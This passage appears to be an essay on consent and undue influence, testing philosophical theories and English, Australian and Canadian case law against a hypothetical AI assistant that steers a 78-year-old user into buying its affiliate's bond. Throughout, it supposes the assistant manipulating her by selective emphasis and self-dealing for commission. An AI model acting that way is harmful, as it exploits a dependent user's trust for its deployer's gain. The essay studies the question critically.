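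John Christman offered a more usable historical test. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not reject it after considering how it developed, as long as nothing is distorting her reflection. To apply it, someone would show Ruth which facts the assistant had stressed, which it had left out and what the affiliate earned, then ask whether she still stood by her choice. She might, since few of the persuaded bookshop readers changed their minds when they learned which books were sponsored. The test is difficult to apply because the assistant could also distort her reflection. If Ruth goes home and asks it about what she has learned, her answer the next day no longer shows whether the desire is her own.

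Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, criticise an earlier theory of Tom Dougherty's partly because it would let later approval validate consent that was flawed when the person gave it. They add that the theory can also make later regret a sign that consent was never valid, when in their view people often give valid consent to things they come to regret. If they are right, whether the affiliate had Ruth's permission on the day doesn't depend on whether she is glad next month or in despair next year.

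### How a preference formed

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers how the history of a preference affects consent. In his example, you offer a visitor an ornament from your shelf because you always want others to have what they want. You developed this preference because your family punished you whenever you sought anything for yourself. The preference is your own, you endorse it on reflection, and it might be admirable in someone else. Pettigrew still thinks the visitor does something wrong by taking the ornament, though taking it after a threat would be worse.

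Outside influence alone can't be what weakens this consent, since nearly all preferences have outside influences. Pettigrew doesn't think unjust pressure is enough to explain the weakening either, and uses the case of Holt to show why. Holt never wanted children and has one only because of pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises the childless. Holt used to find play dull and correcting a child authoritarian, but raising the child makes play look like a way of forming a bond and correction like helping a person discover who they are. If Holt now agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, even though the process began with injustice.

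For Pettigrew, the difference is how much room each process leaves for agency. The family's punishments left you little room to decide what to prefer. In another of his cases, a patient agreed to a dangerous operation because everything in their society had taught them that only a productive life has value. The patient had room to think but lacked the resources, such as other ways of seeing the matter. Holt had both the room and the resources, because Holt's preferences changed through close attention to the child.

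In Ruth's case, this makes the two years before the sale relevant. If the assistant became her only source of information about money, she resembles the patient, who was free to think but had heard only one side. If it showed her rival products and urged her to take a month over the decision, she is more like Holt. But Holt spent years with an actual child, who could prove any expectation wrong. Ruth has only descriptions of the bond to consider, and the seller's own system supplies them. Giving these one-sided descriptions more attention may only make them more persuasive.

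Pettigrew discusses unjust social pressure but leaves open how to treat other kinds, so a defender of the assistant could reply that friendly conversation is not an injustice. Klenk gives injustice an even larger role. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that manipulated behaviour is behaviour explained by an injustice, and that technology can enable the injustice. Both approaches therefore need an independent account of what the deployer owed Ruth.

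### Whether autonomy is the right complaint

Sarah Buss thinks philosophers have exaggerated the link between manipulation and autonomy. A manipulator counts on the other person to make a choice, and so doesn't take that choice away. Buss also argues that a rational and autonomous person wouldn't object to every manipulative influence, because some are harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, since people who are falling in love work hard to seem more charming than they are.

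She is right that Ruth chose. The usual reply is that autonomy includes being able to achieve one's own ends, and that false beliefs and pressure both hinder this. A more direct reply for consent is that a patient whose surgeon lied about the risks also made a choice, yet almost everyone agrees that his consent is invalid. Bromwich and Millum's explanation is that the surgeon's deceptive disclosure controlled his decision. If so, making a choice isn't enough to make consent valid. Her point about courtship is harder to dismiss, because a rule against every non-rational influence would condemn much of what people value in one another's company, including some of what Ruth values in her assistant's.

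Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, not because of what it does to anyone's deliberation. According to her abstract, reprinted on Soziopolis, autonomy matters in her view only through our rights against other people's interference. Her evidence includes negotiation, legal advocacy and games, where people manipulate one another and seem to do nothing wrong. In a reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer objects that the morality of these tactics is very much in dispute, and that competitive conventions may explain why we tolerate them. Whoever is right, poker players know that their opponents may try to manipulate them, whereas Ruth thought the assistant was on her side.

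Gibert's view is hard to apply to Ruth without arguing in a circle. Ruth gave up the most obvious right, her right to her £60,000, by consenting, unless her consent was invalid, which is the question at issue. The view therefore needs a different right, such as a right to loyal advice from a system that presents itself as her helper. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, proposes a more general right for cases of online influence in which nobody seems to intend manipulation. Patricia Greenspan ties the wrong of manipulation to the terms of the relationship between the two people. If Gibert or Greenspan is right, studying the assistant's technique will not settle Ruth's case, because the same charming recommendation might be acceptable from an open salesman but not from an adviser.

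### A power that stays unused

Now suppose the assistant doesn't influence Ruth. A neighbour mentions the bond, and Ruth reads a leaflet, thinks about it for a week and tells the assistant to buy. The assistant carries out the order without comment. But if she had wavered, it would have tried to persuade her, and it would have succeeded. No present system could count on persuading a particular person, but assuming that this one could lets us examine the effect of the power alone.

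Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, invented a case with the same structure to challenge the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In the passage, as reproduced in a University of Notre Dame handout, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and is prepared to make sure he does it. But Black "prefers to avoid showing his hand unnecessarily", so he waits to see what Jones will decide. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, and Black never acts. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, because Black played no part in what happened.

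Frankfurt reached this case through a simpler one about threats, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out. The simpler case relies on the idea that a threat excuses people only if it moves them to act. Someone who had already made up his mind and would have ignored the threat cannot use it as an excuse. By the same reasoning, Ruth agreed because of the leaflet and her week of thought, and what the assistant would have done does not help explain her decision.

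Neil Levy disputes this in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*. He imagines a swimmer who would panic in deep water, but who wears a device that would calm her if she tried to rescue someone. She seems able to carry out the rescue even if the device never switches on. If an unused device can add to what a person is able to do, an onlooker who is ready to interfere but never does should be able to reduce it, so Jones may have lost a capacity that responsibility requires. Cova, in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, replies that Frankfurt's cases succeed even if the onlooker changes what Jones can do.

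The dispute about consent is whether a valid yes requires the ability to say no. Levy's argument gives some support to the idea that Ruth lost that ability, since any no would have become a yes. But losing it may not matter if she never tried to use it. John Locke described a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He stays willingly, even though he couldn't have left and whoever locked the door still has to explain why.

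Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary theorist of republican freedom, would still object to the locked door. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) quotes his definition, on which one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. Pettit treats manipulation, like coercion, as interference, so a power to engineer consent counts as a power to interfere. Even if an AI with that power leaves people alone, they choose freely only for as long as it refrains from using it.

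Robert Sparrow applies this to a future AI far more intelligent than any human, and argues that people would live as its pets however kind it was. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues more generally that, with AI, the power to interfere creates unfreedom even if nobody uses it. This is compatible with Frankfurt's view, because Frankfurt asks what explains an act, while Pettit asks how two parties stand to each other. Jones can be responsible for what he did and also be at Black's mercy. Likewise, Ruth's purchase can be entirely her own even though she lives with an assistant that could have overruled her.

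*Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Ian Carter, who explains the harm of unused power differently. He says that people subject to domination are less free because, other things being equal, they are always more likely to suffer interference. The harm then depends on probability, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use hardly reduces anyone's freedom, whereas Pettit would still consider the person under that power unfree.

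### Whether the power makes consent invalid

If an unchecked power to obtain consent made all such consent invalid, the affiliate would have no permission to take Ruth's money even when she ordered the bond unprompted. The usual objection is that this would invalidate far too much consent. Some people have a friend they can't refuse, and some doctors are so trusted that their patients accept any treatment they recommend, good or bad. Nobody thinks these patients have never validly consented.

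A defender can reply that the power of doctors and friends is limited and subject to checks. A doctor can persuade a patient to accept treatment but probably not to sell the house, and sees only one patient at a time. She also works among colleagues, regulators and rival doctors. A friend who misuses her influence may lose the friendship. A system that could get anyone to agree to anything, at any hour and with nobody watching, would lack these limits and checks.

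This is a fair description of the difference, and it explains why unlimited persuasive power would be alarming, but it doesn't show that power alone makes consent invalid. A doctor on a remote island might have no such checks on her, with patients who trust her completely and nobody to supervise her. If she explains an operation honestly, with its risks and alternatives, and a patient agrees because the explanation makes sense, the consent still looks valid despite her unchecked power. She would spoil it by using the patient's trust to push an operation that suits her.

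Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that whatever makes a friendly superintelligence dominating also seems to make God dominating, since God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could stop it. Someone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, a conclusion Luck doubts many people will accept. The parallel is an even bigger problem for the view that overwhelming power voids every agreement with its holder, because then no believer could validly make a vow to God. One can regard such power as a loss of freedom, as a consistent republican might, and still think that the vow was sincere and binding.

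A subtler argument for invalidity is that Ruth might never have dealt with the affiliate had she known that its assistant would have overridden a refusal. Bromwich and Millum criticise a theory of Dougherty's on which consent covers only what a person would accept if she knew all its features. On that theory, Ruth's consent would be invalid. They test the theory on one of Dougherty's own cases, in which Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. It is hard to believe that her consent was therefore invalid, and Dougherty, who accepts that it was, doesn't think Candace did anything wrong. If the affiliate knew about the power and kept quiet, it is in a worse position than Candace, but because of its silence, not because of the power.

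If the power alone invalidated consent, Ruth would also be unable to give the company permission for anything the power covered, however much she wanted to and however carefully she had decided. A rule meant to protect her independence would therefore reduce her control over her own money.

### Whether the power makes consent unverifiable

The unused power may leave Ruth's consent intact without anyone else being able to tell. Take the 100 people from the earlier example, 24 of whom bought from the human seller. Suppose that those 24 would buy without persuasion, and that a system behaves like Black, staying silent when someone is going to buy and persuading everyone else. All 100 sign, and their signatures look the same, although by Frankfurt's reasoning the 24 consented exactly as they would have without the system and the other 76 gave engineered consent.

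Asking the buyers may not separate them either. People who don't notice any steering, like most users of the unlabelled bookshop chatbot, will sincerely report that they made up their own minds, and the 24 will correctly report the same.

But "unverifiable" is too strong. It would be true of Black if he used a secret device that left no trace, whereas a conversational system leaves a transcript. If the transcript shows that Ruth ordered the bond and the assistant only confirmed the order, that is good evidence that the assistant didn't talk her into buying on that occasion. A solicitor who spoke privately to someone at a bedside in 1890 left no such record. Engineers can also run a copy of the system and see what it does when a customer hesitates, which nobody could do with Black.

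Two years of conversation may have prepared Ruth for the bond before anyone mentioned it, without any single remark in the transcript looking suspicious. Selective emphasis is hard to detect without knowing what else the assistant could have said. The deployer normally holds the transcripts, so Ruth's family or a court may see only what it produces. The power therefore makes consent impossible to verify from a yes alone, and difficult for outsiders to verify at all unless the deployer opens its records.

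### Whether the holder must answer for it

That difficulty is a reason to make the deployer show that it held back. The moral basis is a principle that Bromwich and Millum describe as widely accepted. Someone who receives consent has a duty to check it if they have reason to believe there is a substantial chance that it is invalid. A doctor whose patient seems confused after a blow to the head must assess his capacity before accepting his agreement to a risky treatment. Someone who asks a favour just as a loud train passes should ask again instead of relying on a polite nod. The doctor's check may take hours and be expensive, but it is justified because proceeding without valid consent is serious.

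A deployer is well placed to know that its assistant can get people to agree against their interests, because it can test the system and the customer can't. It also profits from the sale. When it accepts two-thirds of a customer's savings because the customer said yes, it is more like the doctor with the confused patient than the friend beside the railway line. The legal presumption of undue influence has a similar effect.

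The principle refers to a substantial probability, however, and having a power doesn't by itself create one. The honest island doctor could mislead her patients but almost certainly won't. The chance that a deployer has used its power also depends on what it gains, what its developers trained the assistant to do, and whether anyone would find out. Carter's emphasis on probability is therefore more useful here than Pettit's emphasis on capacity. A persuasive assistant that earns nothing from what its users buy gives less reason to doubt their consent than an equally persuasive one that sells its owner's bonds.

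Bromwich and Millum reject Dougherty's theory partly because it would oblige two people on a successful first date to spend an hour going through everything that either might find off-putting. A duty to prove restraint at every transaction, even when Ruth's assistant reordered her tea, would be similarly absurd. The duty should grow with what the person stands to lose and with how likely the system is to have influenced her.

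Deployers, particularly those who did nothing wrong, could object that making them prove a negative is unfair. That burden would be unfair to a charming friend, who didn't choose to be charming and can't produce a record of everything she refrained from saying. But a company chose to build its system, decides what the system may recommend, and can keep the evidence. It can also avoid most of the burden by giving up the power where it matters, such as by not letting the assistant sell its affiliates' products.

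Proof of restraint would not satisfy Pettit, who requires that people be able to contest a power effectively when it doesn't serve their interests. Sparrow adds that the power's holder must be "hostage to reason", meaning that those subject to the power can stop it if its justifications fail to convince them. A company may produce a transcript that shows no manipulation in one sale, but Ruth will talk to the same assistant tomorrow, and the company will still decide whether it behaves well.

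## Which relationships raise suspicion, and whether a user's tie to an AI is one

Judges require a persuader to explain how they got someone's consent mainly when the two are in a relationship of influence, in which one party trusts, depends on or is dominated by the other. They look first at the relationship, then for a suspicious transaction. If Ruth's tie to her assistant is not a relationship of this kind, she will have to prove that someone actually pressured or manipulated her, which is much harder.

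### Relationships in which judges assume influence

English judges presume influence in a short list of relationships. In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls gave the examples of parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. The CAUL OER Collective textbook adds religious adviser and disciple. If a client gives her solicitor a house, she does not have to prove that she trusted him, and he cannot argue that she didn't. Lawyers call this presumption irrebuttable, but it covers only the existence of influence, so the solicitor may still show that he did not misuse it.

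Lord Nicholls said that in all these relationships one party is vulnerable and dependent, and nobody normally expects that party to make the other a substantial gift. Marriage is not on the list because spouses often do make each other substantial gifts. He relied on the Australian judge Owen Dixon, who wrote in 1939 that judges knew well how a husband might exploit his wife's confidence, but that a wife who gives her husband a lot of money may simply love him. She can still prove that he had influence over her and took unfair advantage of it. Engaged couples were treated differently, at least in Dixon's 1936 account of Australian law, under which a man had to justify a substantial gift from his fiancée.

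Everyone else has to prove the trust, dependence or domination. Bank customers are the standard example, since they don't normally trust their bank in the necessary way. But the textbook describes *Lloyds Bank v Bundy*, in which a customer guaranteed his son's debts and the bank didn't tell him about the son's financial difficulties. The court found a relationship of trust and confidence, partly because the father had dealt with the bank for so long.

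### What courts found in three families of facts

*Allcard v Skinner* shows that an intelligent and willing person can be in a relationship of influence. Allen (2022) recounts that Miss Allcard was 26 when her priest introduced her to an Anglican sisterhood in 1868. She joined two years later, took a vow of poverty, promised obedience, and gave the sisterhood money and railway stock inherited from her father. The Spectator reported in 1887 that the trial had shown her to be unusually intelligent. Lord Justice Lindley found no evidence that anyone had pressured her to join, and the superior kept nothing for herself. But Miss Allcard could not seek outside advice without the superior's consent, and when she spoke of leaving, the superior told her that she was bound for life. The Court of Appeal held that the sisterhood had failed to rebut the presumption of undue influence. Miss Allcard still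 lost, because she had left in 1879 and did not sue until 1885.

The trial judge had upheld the gifts partly because the donor knew the sisterhood's rules when she joined and had taken advice from her brother, a barrister. Lord Justice Bowen replied that a court should look at her condition when she made the gift. If Ruth's deployer argued that she chose the assistant freely and read its terms two years ago, a judge would likewise want to know how much she depended on it on the day she bought the bond.

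In *Johnson v. Buttress* (1936), the High Court of Australia considered a relationship that was not on any list of those that raise suspicion. John Buttress was a labourer of about 67 who could not read or write and had relied on his wife for practical help. After she died in December 1930, he turned to one relative after another, and between January and March 1931 he made three wills in favour of different people. The last favoured Mary Johnson, a relative of his wife's who had been kind to her in her final illness. Five weeks later he gave Mrs Johnson his cottage, which was nearly all he owned. By then he was spending much of his time at her house and relying on her family to manage a violent quarrel with his tenants.

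Justice Dixon held that the doctrine applies whenever one person occupies or assumes a position that naturally involves influence over another, or the other's trust or dependence. Mr Buttress had known Mrs Johnson for more than twenty years, but he had come to depend on her over about two months. Dixon counted the gift itself as evidence, since a man who gives away his only property shows how much he trusts the recipient. That reasoning is slightly circular, because the gift helps to prove the influence that is supposed to explain it, but Dixon had plenty of other evidence.

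Justice Starke, one of Dixon's colleagues, doubted that there was any special relationship but thought the trial judge could fairly infer that Mrs Johnson had put undue pressure on the old man. Dixon was sure of the relationship but thought the direct evidence of misuse too thin. Although they reached the same result, their disagreement shows how uncertain case-by-case proof can be.

Canada has a broader test. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Geffen v. Goodman Estate* (1991), a woman with a history of mental illness inherited her mother's house. Her brothers worried that she would sell it and that they would have to support her. She later signed a trust that let her live there for life and then divided the property among all her mother's grandchildren, although her will left everything to her own children. Justice Wilson asked whether "the potential for domination inheres in the nature of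 the relationship itself", and found that potential in the siblings' relationship. The Court upheld the trust because the brothers showed, among other things, that they had seen little of her at the time, that she was not relying on them and that they mainly wanted to protect her.

An English claimant who has to prove trust could hardly have succeeded on those facts, but in Canada the potential for domination was enough to make the brothers explain themselves. Wilson also defined domination very loosely, as exercising a persuasive influence. If judges read that literally, it would cover any good salesman and nearly every chatbot in the persuasion experiments. The requirement of a "relationship" has to narrow the definition, since a single conversation with a stranger scarcely counts as one.

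### The signs that judges look for

Lord Nicholls thought that no single word captured all these cases and that trust, reliance, vulnerability and control each described some of them. The Australian textbook takes a longer list from *Union Fidelity Trustee v Gibson*, which includes emotional dependence, education, business sense, character, age and access to independent advice. The facts of the cases suggest more specific signs that a court could look for in dealings with an AI system.

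| Sign | In a human relationship | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| One party manages the other's affairs | The Johnsons took over Mr Buttress's dispute with his tenants | The system pays bills or moves money |
| One party habitually follows the other's advice | Mr Buttress quoted Mrs Johnson's opinions on family matters | The user acts on recommendations without checking them |
| One party has much less knowledge or skill | Mr Buttress could not read the document he signed | The user cannot judge the product without the system's explanation |
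| One party depends on the other emotionally | Mr Buttress was newly widowed and needed looking after | The user talks to the system every day for comfort |
| One party has lost touch with other advisers | Miss Allcard needed permission to consult outsiders | The user has stopped asking family or professionals |

The legal scholar Robert Flannigan distinguishes two kinds of trust, which helps with borderline cases. Haughey (2012) quotes his account in *The Fiduciary Explanation for Presumed Undue Influence*. In vigilant trust, an employer who trusts an agent still watches for signs of disloyalty. In deferential trust, a person leaves the judgment to someone else, perhaps out of affection or because the other is an expert, and the other knows it. Haughey argues that courts are suspicious because a deferential person gives someone else access to her decision-making. Outsiders can't see this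 because she appears to be acting alone, as Ruth appears to have done when she made her purchase.

### Four kinds of AI system

Someone who uses a search tool to compare savings rates usually looks at several results, picks one and leaves. They stay vigilant if they trust the tool at all, and it manages none of their affairs. A person who puts every question to the same chatbot and no longer checks the answers is harder to classify. Judges would probably treat her like a bank customer, who can prove a relationship of influence only in unusual circumstances.

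Shopping agents have more power over money. OpenAI has opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026). Dots can send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive said its competing agent, Muse, had drawn more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada within a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026).

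An agent can have access to an account without having influence over its owner. If it has permission to spend, it can buy a coat without persuading anyone, and if the coat is a bad choice, the owner's complaint is that the agent misused its authority. She will also see the coat when it arrives, which keeps her vigilant. But access is evidence of a relationship of influence, because an agent that reads someone's email and pays her bills is managing her affairs much as the Johnsons managed Mr Buttress's. It also learns what she can afford and what worries her, so an agent that starts by ordering groceries may become an adviser without anyone deciding that it should.

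Lord Justice Lindley described the typical relationship of influence as one in which a person has a duty to advise another or to manage his property. Ruth's assistant already does both, whether or not anyone has recognised a duty. But a court can't classify an assistant from its code alone, because the result would be different for a finance director using the same software to check cash flow. In *Westmelton v Archer and Schulman*, another case in the textbook, a company agreed to give its solicitor a share of its profits instead of his full fee. Solicitors are on the automatic list, but the company knew more about commerce and finance than most solicitors do, and the court was satisfied that the company had not relied on any trust in him.

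Companions usually have the strongest emotional tie to the user and the least to do with money. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that their ability to adapt to a user's personality and tastes may give them more influence over what the user does. Influence that begins in another part of a person's life can extend to her finances. In *McCulloch v Fern*, the leaders of a sect repeatedly told an isolated and frail follower that paying their mortgage was part of a divine plan, and the court readily presumed undue influence. A companion that comforts a lonely user every night may gain similar influence, though one that plays word games with a student on the bus won't.

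### Whether a machine can be the other party

All these cases had a human on each side. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, see a risk of undue influence in the same expertise and personalisation that make these services useful. They start from the difficulty that courts have generally applied the doctrine between humans, whereas an AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined.

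One way to deal with this is to treat the user's tie to the AI as a relationship in its own right. The family law scholar Clare Huntington does so for AI companions in *AI Companions and Family Law*. She argues that users are in a relationship with a companion because they experience it as one, and some say they feel closer to it than to their best human friend. She accepts that the companion feels nothing in return. That hardly matters for undue influence, since Mr Buttress would have depended on Mrs Johnson just as much if she had secretly disliked him.

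Huntington uses family law because it already deals with attachment and the vulnerability attachment brings. Legislators and judges intervene in families when one person has too much power over another, and she wants them to treat the imbalance between technology companies and users of companions the same way. In a later essay, *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law* (2026), Huntington asks whether people should be able to appoint a companion as a health care proxy, who makes medical decisions for someone who can't. If legislators allowed that, the companion would hold a position rather like a guardian's, and guardians are on the automatic list.

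In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) describe technology as a social relationship between groups of people. On that view, the relationship to examine is the one between Ruth and the deployer. They want courts to judge companies by objective standards of conduct, which do not require finding a state of mind in a program. They argue that the best reason to inquire into a human defendant's state of mind is to avoid deterring people from valuable speech or action, and that software has no such freedom to protect. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional, but Ruth's dependence is the same whichever view is right.

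Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Suppose the deployer had paid someone to ring Ruth every morning for two years, look after her bills and advise her on her savings. A court would readily find a relationship of influence, and it is hard to see why the company should be treated more leniently because software made the calls. Ruth would also have trusted a human caller more than the caller's employer, so the deployer would struggle to distinguish the two cases by saying that she trusts the assistant and has barely heard of the company.

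### How a deployer can create the relationship

Comparing an AI with a human works less well when no human has done quite the same job. Marks (2026) takes up this problem in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* for fiduciary duties, which legally require loyalty from people who undertake to act in someone else's interest. He accepts Ayres and Balkin's view that a company using AI for a fiduciary's work should meet a fiduciary's standard, but objects that they assume an answer to the harder question of when AI is doing such work.

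Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain had earlier proposed fiduciary duties for digital platforms in general. Marks thinks the proposal failed because platforms have no defined purpose, and their users delegate little to them and don't become vulnerable by trusting them. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which gives the systems a defined purpose and encourages users to delegate to them and trust them in ways that make users vulnerable. Marks would have courts examine how a company designs and markets a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. Ruth's lawyer would want the advertisements and would search the transcripts for remarks like "I'm always looking out for you".

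Marks regards this self-presentation as new because an instrument's words can create the duty even if nobody at the company planned them. The deployer then owes loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role the system took on. Loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance. Selling Ruth an affiliate's bond looks like self-dealing, so on his account she might win without showing that the assistant influenced her. Fiduciary law and undue influence overlap, and Haughey thinks the presumption is really a form of fiduciary regulation, but a duty of loyalty also covers conflicts of interest that never affected anyone's decision.

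Others want such duties for the whole industry. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes them as a guiding principle for designing conversational agents. Forkast reports that a Stanford policy brief of August 2026, *Designing Loyalty*, would impose them on everyone who builds or deploys AI agents, since disclosure doesn't stop an agent from steering users towards its developer's interests. Marks's test is narrower and easier to defend, because a court has little reason to impose such duties on a search tool that comes with no promises and manages nothing for its users.

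He also believes that courts can begin now, without legislation. Tech Policy Press's *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* is much less optimistic, and reports significant gaps after testing UK law on four imagined assistants. One was a companion that gradually drew its user towards more intolerant politics. The doctrine of undue influence would not help that user, because they have signed nothing and given nothing away, so Marks could be right about Ruth even if the gaps are real.

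### Knowing it is a machine, and agreeing not to rely on it

A court asks whether a person came to trust or depend on the other party, which can happen even when she knows exactly what that party is. Miss Allcard knew what a sisterhood was, and Huntington's users become attached to their companions even though they know they are programs. A deployer will point out that its users know they are talking to software, and some of them probably do keep their distance for that reason. Marks's more modest concession, that people may reasonably expect less of a "doctor bot" than of a doctor, seems right. The user's knowledge may therefore limit what the deployer owes Ruth, but it doesn't show that she was independent.

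The terms of service may also say that the assistant gives no financial advice and that nobody should rely on it. Marks would not let companies escape the duties through standard terms, because they would then profit from trust they had cultivated while refusing the accompanying responsibility. A simpler reason to discount the clause is that whether a relationship of influence exists is a question of fact, and accepting the clause two years ago does not make Ruth any less dependent today. A disclaimer could matter if it changed her behaviour. If the assistant refused to recommend investments and sent her elsewhere whenever she asked, the deployer would have good evidence that she did not rely on it for this purchase.

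Deployers deserve the most sympathy when users give a system authority that its deployer never claimed for it. Marks puts such systems at one end of a spectrum, with those that companies market as substitutes for professionals at the other. It seems harsh to hold the deployer of a recipe app responsible because one user has begun to treat its replies as revelation, but courts have been harsh to people in a similar position. In *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna*, an Australian case that Allen describes, a follower read scriptures about giving and decided to give her family home to the founders of a Hare Krishna community. They told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood the teaching, but eventually took it. The judge set the gift aside, although he found no exploitation.

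The founders could have refused the house. A deployer can refuse too, if it knows there is something to refuse. Flannigan's concept of deferential trust includes that knowledge, and a company that stores every conversation is much better able than most people to notice when a user has stopped thinking for herself. If the company had no realistic way of noticing, projected authority alone is a weak basis for suspecting it.

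### A class for companions or proof in each case

Legislators or judges could add AI companions to the list of relationships in which influence needs no proof. Lord Nicholls's reasons for the list would support this, since many users are dependent and people do not ordinarily make large gifts to software companies. Spouses are not on the list because generosity between them is normal and their fortunes usually rise and fall together. A deployer has no such bond with its customer, even if it sells the companion as a girlfriend. An automatic class would also spare users from proving an attachment that may embarrass them. It would put little burden on deployers in ordinary business, since they wouldn't have to explain a monthly subscription.

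Huntington admits that companions are a hard class to define. The features she picks out, engaging directly with users and adapting to them, also describe Ruth's financial assistant and many tutoring programs. A broad definition would make the presumption false for millions of casual users, and the deployer could never rebut it. A narrow one would encourage companies to call their companions something else. In Mr Buttress's case, Justice Dixon warned against limiting the doctrine by listing the people it applies to.

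Requiring proof in each case avoids these problems but is slow and unpredictable, as Dixon's disagreement with Starke suggests. It is also hardest on the most dependent users, who are the least likely to sue.

A presumption that deployers could rebut would be better than either. A user would not have to prove her dependence if she showed that the company offered its system as a companion or adviser and that she had used it regularly for months. The company could rebut the presumption with its own records, for example by showing that she opened the app only twice a month with cooking questions. The presumption would cover Ruth whether the deployer called its product a companion or a budgeting tool. Under existing law, she would have to prove the relationship herself. Two years of daily conversation and paid bills give her a good chance, but the deployer holds most of the evidence.

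## How the presumption shifts the burden of proof

Suppose Ruth can prove that she relied on the assistant to run her finances. The person who alleges a wrong normally has to prove it, so she would also have to show that someone misused her trust, and she has no threat or lie to point to. The presumption of undue influence lets a judge infer misuse from a relationship of influence and a transaction that calls for explanation, which are both easier to prove. The other side then loses unless it rebuts the inference.

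### From two facts to an inference

Lord Nicholls set out the steps in the House of Lords. The claimant must prove that she trusted the defendant to look after her financial affairs, or that he had gained some other kind of ascendancy over her. She must also prove that the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily explain the transaction. The evidential burden then passes to the defendant, who has to produce some evidence that he did not misuse his influence. If he produces none, or none that satisfies the judge, she has normally proved her case.

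In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father short of money persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance as security for his debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure. But none of the children was entirely free of the father's control, and none seemed to understand business. The father never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

Lord Nicholls compared the presumption to a rule about accidents, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the passer-by can't know who was careless inside. But barrels rarely fall when people handle them carefully, and the warehouse owner is in a position to explain what happened. The passer-by can therefore rely on the fall as evidence of carelessness until the owner explains it.

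The overall burden of proof stays with the claimant. If the deployer produces evidence about how the assistant came to recommend the bond, and the judge is evenly undecided, Ruth loses. Some courts go further and shift the burden of persuasion, so the defendant loses if the judge is undecided. Ruth could also win without the presumption, by proving directly what the assistant did to her.

### Christmas presents and life savings

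A barrister in *Etridge* asked the House of Lords to drop the second requirement, so that the relationship alone would shift the burden. Lord Nicholls refused, because every Christmas present from a child to a parent would then need a defence, and so would every reasonable fee that a client agrees to pay a solicitor. He kept Lord Justice Lindley's test from *Allcard v Skinner*, which is whether a gift is too large to put down to "friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives". This limit is even more necessary for AI systems, because some people deal with theirs many times a day.

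Judges used to call the second requirement "manifest disadvantage", a misleading label that made it hard to decide whether a wife met the requirement when she guaranteed her husband's business debts. On a narrow view she obviously did, since she took on a serious risk and got nothing for it, but on a wider view she might gain, since the business often supported the whole family. Lord Nicholls dropped the label and went back to Lindley's question. Wives often give such guarantees for good reasons, so an ordinary guarantee does not suggest that the husband misused his influence, although an unusual one might.

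Ruth's bond is harder to classify than Mr Pritler's gift. The deployer can say that she bought it to earn interest, which is an ordinary motive. But that doesn't explain why a woman of 78 put two-thirds of her savings into a single bond, sold by an affiliate of the company whose assistant recommended it. A judge probably wouldn't want an explanation if she had invested only £2,000, but probably would here, especially if the bond locked up her money for ten years or paid less than its rivals.

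The explanation must also be stronger when the vulnerable person stands to lose more. What it has to show depends on what counts as misuse. Lord Nicholls said that a husband may overstate his business prospects a little, because reasonable husbands do, but that he abuses his influence if his wife leaves the major financial decisions to him and he puts his own interests ahead of hers. By analogy, a deployer could probably defend an assistant that slightly overstated the merits of bonds, but would struggle to defend one that chose this bond for the commission.

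### The inference in numbers

The likelihood ratio can also measure how suspicious a set of facts is by comparing how often those facts occur with and without misuse of influence. The figures below are illustrative unless they come from a named experiment.

Suppose that 5% of dealings of this general kind involve misuse, and that the facts Ruth proves are 20 times as likely if there was misuse as if there wasn't. Her evidence raises the odds of misuse from 1 to 19 to 20 to 19, a chance of about 51%, which just meets the civil standard of the balance of probabilities. If only 1% of such dealings involve misuse, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, a chance of only about 17%.

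| Facts | Prior chance of misuse | Likelihood ratio | New chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Christmas present | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| A suspicious transaction, where misuse is rare | 1% | 20 | 17% |
| A suspicious transaction | 5% | 20 | 51% |
| A gift of nearly everything the person owns | 5% | 200 | 91% |

The last two rows show why a more damaging transaction needs a better explanation. Suppose the defendant produces evidence that is four times as likely if he behaved well as if he didn't. This reduces a 51% chance of misuse to 21%, but a 91% chance only to 72%. To bring the 91% chance below half, he would need evidence that is more than ten times as likely if he behaved well.

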